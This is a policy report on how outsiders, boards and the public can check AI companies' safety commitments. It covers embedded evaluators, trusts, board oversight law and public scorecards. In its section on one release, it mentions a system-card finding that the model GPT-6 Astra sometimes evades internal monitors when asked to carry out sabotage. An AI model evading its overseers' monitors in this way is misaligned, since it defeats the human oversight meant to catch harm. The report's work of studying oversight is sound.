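A stricter rule applies to what employees tell Apollo. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week in August. If August falls within the agreed period, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it finds. If August falls outside that period, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't report the engineer's remark.

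This rule exists because an engineer can misremember and a rumour is hard to correct once it is published. But it leaves OpenAI in control of the kind of information that made conversations with staff worth having. Requiring OpenAI to confirm, deny or decline within ten working days would help, because it could not then keep a finding out of the report by leaving the request unanswered.

The right to publish conclusions is also less useful when evaluators can't publish the evidence, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November findings showed. But METR could say that material was missing, which was an improvement on the summer's arrangement at OpenAI.

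### Who selects, who pays and who can end the work

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators station inside large banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company concedes the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators, while a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot remove them.

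Companies can still choose good evaluators. METR has published criticism of both companies, and Mowshowitz considers all four of OpenAI's choices credible. The effect on evaluators who have not yet been invited is more worrying, because they can see what kind of organisation gets invited.

Evaluators can have a conflict of interest because a company pays them or, less familiarly, because they depend on it for access. METR can afford to work without a fee because donors committed around $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026, but it still could not do this work without access from the companies.

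Anthropic's other large partner, the consulting firm Accenture, is less independent. Anthropic named it as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions this alongside an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own requirements for evaluators include freedom from financial or operational dependence. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, so it may not be dependent in that sense. But a harsh report could damage the companies' joint business, and readers can't know whether that risk led Accenture to soften its findings.

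Individual staff can have conflicts of interest even when their organisation does not. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company. A possible acquisition can create a conflict for the whole organisation. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is reassuring about Goodfire's motives, but an assessor that receives such an offer should still have to disclose it.

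Press accounts of the two programmes say much less about who can end the work early. A company that has given up its veto over publication could still withdraw access in the third month, just as a finding takes shape. An agreement could deal with this in two sentences:

> The company may end the assessment early only if the evaluator has broken the security rules. The evaluator may then publish the date, the company's stated reason and the questions it had not yet answered.

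### Random assignment and central payment in Gujarat

Nobody has tested such arrangements experimentally at AI companies. The best evidence on what happens when auditors no longer depend on the firms they audit comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Certain polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

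*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. The researchers left 240 under the old system. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians then did back-checks, repeating the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

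The old system had largely failed. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but the back-checks showed that 59 percent did. Many of the reported readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the plants' emissions varied), and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

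This is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives can affect both the report and the conduct it describes. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the study doesn't show which change produced the results and can't be cited as evidence for central payment alone.

The comparison with AI companies is imperfect in other ways. A technician can check whether an auditor reported truthfully by measuring the same chimney a few weeks later. No instrument can check the claim that training did not incentivise subversion, and two honest evaluators could disagree about it. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and enough auditors to reassign among them, while only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier AI company. The state regulator could punish plants that exceeded the limits, which gave them a reason to clean up once the reports became accurate.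 The White House Accord is not backed by a similar power to punish. False reporting was also widespread among Gujarat's auditors before the reform, and no comparable evidence exists against AI evaluators, so a similar reform would probably change less.

Back-checks are the easiest part to copy. OpenAI already has both Apollo and METR working with its training records. It could let METR pick ten of Apollo's analyses at random and repeat them, and let Apollo do the same with METR's. Central payment would take longer, because the companies would have to pay into a common fund and let someone else decide who gets the money. Six companies have promised under the Accord to engage outsiders, so they could start the fund without waiting for a law. Random assignment makes little sense with so few evaluators, but an independent body could still choose among the qualified ones.

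### What the companies want to protect

AI companies fear that evaluators will carry trade secrets to rivals, which is reasonable because the same few organisations work for several competitors. Anthropic gives this as its reason for withholding model architecture, but says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. A person familiar with earlier dealings told Reuters that the hardest disputes arise when a fact is both valuable intellectual property and relevant to the risk.

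Security is the second concern, as it is with compliance reviewers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The third concern is that some findings are dangerous in themselves. A full account of how to get past a company's biological safeguards or switch off its monitoring would help the people those measures are meant to stop.

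Evaluators accept most of this but dispute how much secrecy it justifies. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels and keeps material at the strictest level from most of its own staff. Its team at Anthropic works under this restriction, so METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see what the team learns. Apollo likewise gives sensitive information to as few people as practical. Company-owned devices and escorted visits, which METR and Redwood accepted at OpenAI, further reduce the risk of leaks. With these precautions in place, fear of leaks is a much stronger reason to restrict what evaluators take out of the building than to restrict what they see inside it. METR also asked in October for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about every limit on access, none of which requires a company to publish a trade secret.

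Technical methods can replace some of the trust. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss safeguards for letting outsiders examine a model's internals remotely. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators have secrets too. A developer that learns a test's questions can train the model on them, deliberately or by accident, which makes the test useless. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers have described a privately run evaluation in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts, and they expect this protection to matter most for cybersecurity and for tests by governments. This method suits a fixed set of questions with answers that a computer can score. An evaluator who is still working out what to ask needs to read the training records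 and talk to the people who produced them.

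## What boards and trusts need in order to detect non-compliance

An evaluator inside an AI company can report a problem but cannot stop a release. Managers can, and only the directors, or whoever can replace the directors, can overrule them. To detect and respond to a breach of the safety policy, a board needs information that does not come only through the chief executive, the expertise to understand it, and the power to act when the chief executive disagrees.

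A board can lack information, expertise or power even when it has the other two. Suppose a company's evaluators planned 300 runs of a dangerous hacking task but stopped after 30, all unsuccessful, because the launch date was close. If the chief executive tells the board only that the model failed the task, even an expert board with full powers has no reason to intervene. If the board receives the full log but no director realises how little 30 unsuccessful runs can rule out, the directors may take the result as proof that the model is harmless. If they understand the result but the chief executive controls the votes that elect them, the company may release the model despite their objections.

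### How OpenAI's directors learned of the test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve releases of OpenAI's most capable models. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's prior approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made this public in The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but later acknowledged that it had and that the board had approved the test only afterwards.

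An excerpt from journalist Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist*, published in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025, describes how OpenAI's directors found out about the breach. An employee stopped one of the independent directors in the corridor as the director was leaving a six-hour board meeting, and asked whether they knew about it. According to Hagey, neither the chief executive, Sam Altman, nor the president, Greg Brockman, had mentioned the breach during the meeting.

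The directors had the authority to demand an explanation, and at least some of them knew enough about AI safety to see why the missing approval mattered, but they had no routine way to hear about it. A register of obligations would have listed the joint board's approval, and anyone who compared that entry with a list of tests on real users would have found the gap. Instead, the board depended on one employee's willingness to speak up and on a chance meeting.

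Hagey also describes a smaller check that worked. Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, but when Helen Toner, a director who worked at a Georgetown University research centre, asked to see the approvals, she found only one. She needed only the habit of asking for the document to discover this, not technical expertise.

### What the directors said in November 2023

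On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power*, notes that people still dispute why the board dismissed him.

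Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said that he had given them inaccurate information on several occasions about the company's few formal safety processes, so the board had hardly any way to know how well those processes were working. Altman said he disagreed with her recollection. OpenAI's new chair, Bret Taylor, pointed to an independent review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, led to the dismissal.

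Toner's complaint and the review's findings can both be true, because her complaint is mostly about information. A board that no longer trusts what its chief executive tells it about safety procedures cannot say whether the products are safe. The review does count against the popular story that the directors had discovered a dangerous model, but it doesn't establish that they had the information they needed.

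By then, the directors had found other sources. Hagey reports that Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a director, gave the independent directors documents about Altman's conduct, many of them from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. But the directors shared almost none of this evidence when they announced their decision. Employees and investors had only a brief statement to explain the removal of a popular chief executive, and nearly all the employees threatened to leave.

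OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. Smaller powers might have been more useful. A board that can delay one release, order an outside review or demand records can act on a suspicion without putting the company at risk, and it gains evidence it can show to others if the dispute gets worse.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tries to keep its directors independent of managers and investors by letting people with no financial stake choose most of them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five members who would choose a growing share of the board, eventually a majority.

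On 21 October 2026, the Trust had four members. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists them as Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, who had just joined. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Trustees serve one-year terms. When Fontaine joined, Anthropic explained that the existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company.

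The Trust holds a special share, called Class T, that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The share carries no right to profits and generally no vote on other shareholder business. The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to elect directors willing to do so.

When Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority. That majority ended in May 2026, when Jay Kreps, another of the Trust's directors, resigned. On 7 October, the blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted three directors elected by the Trust, three elected by shareholders, and one empty Trust seat. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. For about five months, the Trust's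 directors could not have forced through a safety measure that the other three opposed, because Amodei could have broken the tie. This required no deliberate attempt to weaken the Trust. A rule letting the Trust's lead director break ties while one of its seats is empty would solve the problem.

#### What the Trust must hear

Version 3.2 of Anthropic's safety policy took effect on 29 April 2026. According to Anthropic's summary of the changes, the Trust may now request an external review of a risk report, must approve the company's choice of reviewers, and must receive regular briefings. The Trust also receives staff criticism of each risk report. According to loops, Anthropic must notify the Trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares.

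The briefings are a weaker check than the external reviews. Managers presumably prepare them and will leave out any breach they have overlooked, and "regular" does not specify how often briefings take place. A Trust-approved external reviewer can give the Trust information that management did not select, but the Trust had not used its power to request a review of the August report. Reviews would be more likely to happen if they were the default and the Trust had to give a reason for skipping one.

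#### What changed with the share offering

Anthropic filed for a public share offering on 26 October and listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The offering kept the Trust and gave the seven co-founders a new source of power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters and is held by an entity the founders own together.

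| | Before the offering | After the offering |
|---|---|---|
| **Directors not elected by the Trust** | Common shareholders elected two, preferred shareholders one | All voting shareholders elect them; the founders' share has 50.1% of the votes |
| **Public information about the Trust's rules** | Trust agreement unpublished | Filing describes its powers and the share structure |
| **Ways to overrule the Trust** | Probably a large majority of shareholders, under the unpublished agreement | On one reading of the filing, founders and employees together |
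| **If the founders leave** | No special founders' share | The founders' share eventually lapses; the Trust keeps its right to elect directors |

Before the filing, outsiders could only guess how easily someone could remove the Trust's powers. Four days earlier, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, had called the Trust opaque because Anthropic had not disclosed the terms governing it. The company's certificate of incorporation barred shareholders from converting the Class T share into ordinary stock without the Trust's consent. But loops presumed that the trust agreement gave a large majority of shareholders some way to dissolve the Trust, and Anthropic had mentioned such a failsafe in 2023.

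Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. If he is right, outside investors can no longer override the Trust to protect their returns, which is an improvement. But founders and employees acting together defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, so the Trust would be most vulnerable in a dispute with a popular chief executive.

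Each founder has one vote on how to use their joint share, and a majority normally decides, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which the company takes the share back without payment. The Trust would then have more influence over the company than anyone else. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that directors would serve staggered three-year terms from that point. Shareholders would therefore need longer to replace the board.

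Accounts differ on whether the Trust can freely choose a majority of the board. According to the filing's cover, the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up the majority. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* adds that nobody can appoint or remove one of these, the seventh director, without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. Head Topics rewrites other outlets' stories, so this claim needs checking against the full filing. But the word "generally" leaves room for such an exception, and The Standard reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. If the account is correct, the Trust can fill only three seats on its own, the same number as the shareholders.

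### Is the Trust too weak?

Critics had doubts about the Trust well before the offering. By 2024 it had the right to appoint three of five directors but had appointed only one, and none of its remaining members had technical expertise in AI. It has since filled more of its seats, which partly addresses the criticism, though less convincingly because it left one empty for five months.

The complaint about skill is still partly right. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members have run large organisations, advised governments and managed a financial crisis, and Stubbs has spent a career judging scientific evidence, but none of them is known for testing AI models. A trustee with that background can ask what would have led the company to a different conclusion but may not notice a flaw in the test. The Trust could fix this by hiring one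 or two technical advisers who report only to the trustees and read each risk report before the trustees discuss it.

Critics also question whether the trustees are independent. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first ones. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He calls the design "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Trustees own no shares in the company, which removes one conflict of interest. But they may have another if they want to work at Anthropic later, and Cuéllar's move showed that trustees can take jobs there. There is no sign that the prospect of a job influenced his decisions as a trustee. Requiring future trustees to wait two years before joining the company would avoid this doubt about their decisions.

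Directors elected by the Trust who put safety ahead of profit could defend that decision in court if they had followed a careful process. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of people the company affects. The filing also warns investors that the company may delay or give up opportunities for the sake of that mission. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told Time magazine in 2024 that these directors owe duties to shareholders too, and the magazine inferred that they could probably not act as drastically as OpenAI's board had. That inference overstates the legal obstacle, although the directors would still have to live with the reaction of staff and investors.

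The most serious weakness may be that the Trust is far removed from individual release decisions. Anthropic's managers approve releases, and Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus explicitly requiring that such decisions be left to the board. If the Trust learned on a Monday that Anthropic would release an untested model on Friday, it could call its directors, threaten to replace them, or ask for a review that would come too late. Two of the Trust's directors, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee. Giving them the explicit right to delay a release by 14 days would largely fix this weakness.

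### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI has given its safety committee that kind of power. Since October 2025, its commercial business has been a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26 percent of the shares but can appoint and remove every director, whereas Anthropic's Trust elects only a majority. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI accepted these terms in a memorandum with California's attorney general, as Stokel-Walker describes, so they would be harder to drop than a commitment in a voluntary policy.

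The committee's leadership also has more technical skill. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, to its board. He founded the organisation that METR grew out of and was one of the Trust's first members.

The committee's access to information is harder to judge. Kolter is not a director of the commercial company, but he is allowed to attend its board meetings and see what its directors receive on AI safety, the Associated Press reported in November 2025. Christiano attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer. These rights protect against a chief executive who tells the company's board one thing and the foundation another, but not against one who leaves something out of the board papers, as Hagey says happened with the test in India. To detect such omissions, the committee needs the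 right to question staff and read the underlying records without going through management.

Altman or someone he designates still makes ordinary release decisions, so the committee has to notice a problem and step in. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it has never needed to use its power or is reluctant to. The committee could publish how many releases it has delayed each year without revealing any secrets.

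OpenAI's arrangement is less independent because many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they supervise. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, thinks the settlement gives stronger protection than earlier proposals did, but told Stokel-Walker that with this overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". If the company's board approved a release that breached the policy, most of the people with the power to remove its directors might have to remove themselves. Kolter serves only on the foundation side, which partly addresses the problem. The foundation could apply the same arrangement to every member of the safety committee.

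### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

None of the three has a separate body like the Trust or OpenAI's foundation. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders hold a majority of the votes. DeepMind spent years negotiating for more autonomy from Google, until Google ended the talks in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal. Under DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils review the plan for a model that nears a threshold. These councils may have excellent information and more skill than any board, but they cannot overrule the executives who appoint them.

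Microsoft's February 2025 framework leaves deployment decisions to executive officers or their delegates and makes the process subject to internal audit and board oversight. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its directors are freer to disagree with the chief executive than Meta's are. They also oversee a huge software business, so a skipped AI evaluation would be only one of many subjects needing their attention.

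Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, chairs its board and controls a majority of the shareholder votes. Even a well-informed board can't overrule him for long, because he can replace the directors. Google and Meta have both signed the White House Accord, which provides for a board committee, but at Meta he could replace the directors on that committee too.

### What the law requires of directors

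Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both incorporated in Delaware. Delaware law gives directors a duty of oversight, which the Court of Chancery set out in the *Caremark* case in 1996. The state's Supreme Court explained in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) that directors breach this duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that reports to them on compliance, or if they have such a system and knowingly ignore its warnings. Carelessness alone is not a breach, and judges dismiss most claims against directors under this duty early.

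*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception. Blue Bell Creameries, an American ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria. Three people died, and in 2015 the company recalled everything it made. A shareholder sued the directors, but a lower court dismissed the case, partly because Blue Bell had nominally complied with food regulations and its managers had regularly reported to the board on operations.

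Delaware's Supreme Court revived the case without deciding whether the directors were liable. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no rule that managors had to tell it about safety problems, and no schedule for discussing them. Managers had received several reports of contamination in the years before the recall, but the minutes did not show that they had told the board. The court reasoned that food safety is "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream, so directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor it themselves. The parties later settled for $60 million.

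The test in India was similar, except that the law required food safety but not the joint safety board's approval. Delaware courts have been reluctant to hold directors responsible for failing to monitor ordinary business risks. In 2022, the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that had been hacked, partly because the shareholders had not shown that the company broke any cybersecurity law. By that logic, a board that ignored a purely voluntary safety policy might face no liability.

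California's SB 53 weakens this defence, because it requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. Directors who repeatedly learn that staff are skipping required tests, and do nothing, are now ignoring possible violations of law. A shareholder could also argue that preventing catastrophic misuse is as central to Anthropic or OpenAI as food safety was to Blue Bell. The argument is weaker for Microsoft or Google, which sell many other products. How a court would apply *Marchand* to an AI safety policy remains uncertain.

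Shareholders bring the claim on the company's behalf, and any money normally goes to the company, so a person harmed by a model gains nothing directly even if the claim succeeds. The standard is also low. A board that created a committee, put safety on its agenda and received a quarterly report would probably meet it, even if the chief executive's office wrote the whole report.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about who does what. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025, and Meta declined. For models that pose systemic risk, signatories must divide four responsibilities:

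| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| **Oversight** | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces the risk | A committee of the board |
| **Ownership** | Managing the risk day to day | The heads of research or product teams |
| **Support and monitoring** | Helping those teams and checking their work | A chief risk officer who does not run research or products |
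| **Assurance** | Telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate | A chief audit executive, with outside assessors where appropriate |

The Code also requires companies to give these people enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. This addresses the need for information and, to some extent, skill. But it does not let the oversight committee stop a release, so a company could comply with this part of the Code and still have a fully informed board that can do very little about what it learns.

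### A quarterly report on one page

A board that meets a few times a year cannot read every evaluation log. It needs a short report that highlights broken or changed promises, written by someone the chief executive cannot dismiss alone. In the invented example below, the head of internal audit writes the report and sends it to the directors and the chief executive at the same time. The chief executive may attach comments but may not edit it.

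**Company X: report to the board on the safety policy, July to September**

| | Number | What the board should know |
|---|---|---|
| **Obligations due** | 24 | The auditor compared this list with release dates and access logs |
| **Met on time** | 19 | The auditor checked 6 of them against original records and found no errors |
| **Late** | 2 | Biology test of Model B: 8 days late, while 300 staff were using the model. Risk report: 3 days late |
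| **Waived** | 2 | Outside hacking test of Model B: the chief executive waived it on 20 August, two days before release, because no tester was free until October. Retest of a filter: the safety officer waived it on 3 September, calling the update minor |
| **Missed without a waiver** | 1 | Nobody logged access to the model weights from 11 to 17 September |
| **Staff reports** | 3 new | Two were already open. Investigators confirmed one and could not substantiate three. One remains open; it concerns an executive, so only the committee chair has the details. Staff filed 7 new reports last quarter |
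| **Reviewers' disagreements** | 2 | Hacking ability of Model B: evaluators scored it at 22%, the stress-testing team at 36%; the threshold is 40%. Sabotage risk: management calls it "very low", the outside reviewer "low" |
| **Changes to the policy** | 1 | On 28 August, the chief executive changed "before release" to "before release where practicable" in the clause on outside tests. The old wording applied when Model B went on sale |
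| **Not checked** | 2 | The second research cluster; messages between executives |
| **Decisions for the board** | 3 | Whether to restrict Model B until an outsider has tested it; which hacking score to use; whether to keep the change of 28 August |

The totals are the least useful part. They show only that the company met 19 of 24 obligations on time, and a manager could improve that figure by splitting easy obligations into several rows. The details about Model B are more worrying. Two teams disagree about how close it is to the threshold, the company released it without the outside test that could have settled the disagreement, and six days later the chief executive loosened the clause that required the test. Each of these facts may have an innocent explanation, but a board that heard about them at three separate meetings might never connect them.

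The committee should also ask why staff reports fell from seven to three. Staff may have seen fewer problems, or they may have been afraid to report them. The committee chair could invite a few employees from the evaluation team to speak without managers present, and ask each of them whether they know of anything that should be in the report but isn't.

Directors with no technical background could decide two of the three questions. To choose between 22 and 36 percent, they would need help from an adviser who works for neither team. The minutes should record what the board decided, who disagreed and what management must do by when. Once a year, the committee should have an outsider rebuild one quarter's report from the original logs without seeing the auditor's version, and then compare the two.

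## What the public can check from published documents

Anyone can compare what a company has published with what it promised. By contrast, auditors and embedded evaluators need the company to give them access, and directors rely on managers for most of what they learn.

How much the public can check depends on the promise. Outsiders can fully check whether and when a company published a document, and which subjects it covers. They can partly check test results by judging the method and trying some tests on the released model, but they usually lack the original questions, the raw answers and the version without safeguards. They can verify almost nothing about internal decisions or security. For example, OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The public can see that the model has not been released,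 but not what the safety review found.

### One release set against its promises

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 under two policies, its Preparedness Framework and the *Frontier Governance Framework* it had published in May to comply with California's SB 53. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI promised in the newer policy to assess each new model in four categories and assign it a tier from one to three in each. The categories are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The table compares promises from both policies with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

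| OpenAI's promise | What it published | What an outsider can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the scope of testing, results for each risk category it tracks, and its reasons for release | A system card dated 3 September, with a chapter on the Preparedness Framework | **Fully:** when the card appeared and what it covers |
| Assign a risk tier in each of four categories | No tiers | **Fully:** that the card has none. **Not at all:** whether staff assigned them internally |
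| Show externally that safeguards are sufficient | Among other results, refusal rates against a fixed set of jailbreaks, for the model without its production filters | **Partly:** anyone can attack the released product, but not the unfiltered model |
| Protect a model with Critical cyber capability during development | A description of encrypted checkpoints, tighter access, monitoring, and a pause for work that fell short | **Hardly at all:** whether the protections work, or whether all such work stopped |

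OpenAI has committed to different safeguards for each tier, so with the tiers missing, a reader can't tell which safeguards the framework required for Astra.

OpenAI devoted about fifty pages of the card to loss of control, covering Astra's alignment and how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour. Some findings are unwelcome, such as that Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage. Others are encouraging but hard to check. For example, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders can't repeat the simulation because the tasks came from OpenAI's own staff.

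Published results can also change. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI had altered several benchmark figures in its launch announcement by the following day. The system card's dated change log records that on 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. OpenAI deserves credit for this correction, but a change log contains only the changes the company decides to list. Anyone who wants to hold a company to its figures should therefore save a copy of them on the day of release.

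### STREAM: a standard for reporting tests

Even a long system card can leave out what a reader needs to judge a test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological ability, meaning tests with a fixed set of questions or tasks. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and arrived at 28 criteria in six groups:

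| Group | Criteria | Examples of what the report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which kind of attacker and which dangerous ability the test concerns |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | How many questions the test has, and how graders marked the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model the testers used, and which safeguards were active |
| Model performance | 3 | The average or best score, the number of runs and the uncertainty |
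| Baseline performance | 5 | Who took the test for comparison, and how well they did |
| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would overturn the conclusion, and how long staff had to consider the results before release |

Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, so no test has to meet them all. For example, a test with a human baseline and answers marked only by another model would have to meet 23.

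For each criterion, a grader gives 1 point if the report satisfies it, 0.5 if the report meets only a stated minimum, and 0 otherwise. One criterion concerns how strongly a test can show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability. Suppose a model scores 54 percent on questions about solving problems in a virology laboratory. Three versions of the report, the last adapted from an example by McCaslin and colleagues, would receive different grades:

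| Text of the report | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The model scored 54 percent. We do not believe it adds significantly to the risk." | 0 | The reader cannot tell whether this test could have shown otherwise |
| "A low score on this test is strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill. The model scored 54 percent." | 0.5 | The company explains how strong the evidence is, but not what counts as low |
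| "Before the test, we decided that a score under 60 percent would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill. Science undergraduates score 60 percent, and these multiple-choice questions are easier than real laboratory work. We would have followed a higher score with more tests. The model scored 54 percent." | 1 | The company gives the range, the reason for it, and when it was set |

A company could get full marks even if 60 percent is the wrong cut-off. A virologist who thought the published figure far too high could then explain why. This criterion is meant to get companies to publish information such as OpenAI's unpublished thresholds for biology, which METR asked about in 2025.

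STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a company can get a high score for a thorough account of a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues therefore warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. They also count only what is in the model report. If the creators of a benchmark published a human baseline in their own paper and the company doesn't repeat it, the company loses the points. This saves readers from searching for the evidence, though it seems strict.

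Some details could help someone build a weapon. A company can leave these out without losing points if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's statement in the report. This gives readers a little outside evidence about the details they can't see.

### Scoring companies from public evidence

A broader approach is to score what companies have done about all their commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on eight commitments, which 15 of them made in 2023 and Apple joined in 2024. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator, using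 only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Apple was last with 13 percent.

A company scored 0 on an indicator if its documents showed too little or if the researchers found no documents, even though the companies had promised public reporting in only one of the eight commitments. Only Google and Inflection got the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, but the other fourteen companies may also have given such teams resources or authority. Adobe's score of 37 percent means that the researchers found sufficient evidence for 11 of the 30 indicators. Adobe may have met some or all of the others without publishing anything about them.

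This problem is most serious for the security of model weights, where companies have good reasons to say little. Eleven companies scored 0, and the average was 17 percent. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 percent, but the individual scores it describes average 17 percent.) These figures show how little companies disclose, and are poor evidence of how well they protect their models. Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company met each security indicator from public evidence, so the others could probably disclose more without making their models easier to steal.

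The method can also give scores that are too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Marking each indicator as kept, broken, not shown or not applicable would be more informative.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader still. In the July edition, experts graded nine companies in six areas on a scale from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. It described the previous edition's graders as an independent panel, according to Cumming (2025) in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*.

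| Area | Indicators | Best grade | Companies with an F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 4 |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | 2 |
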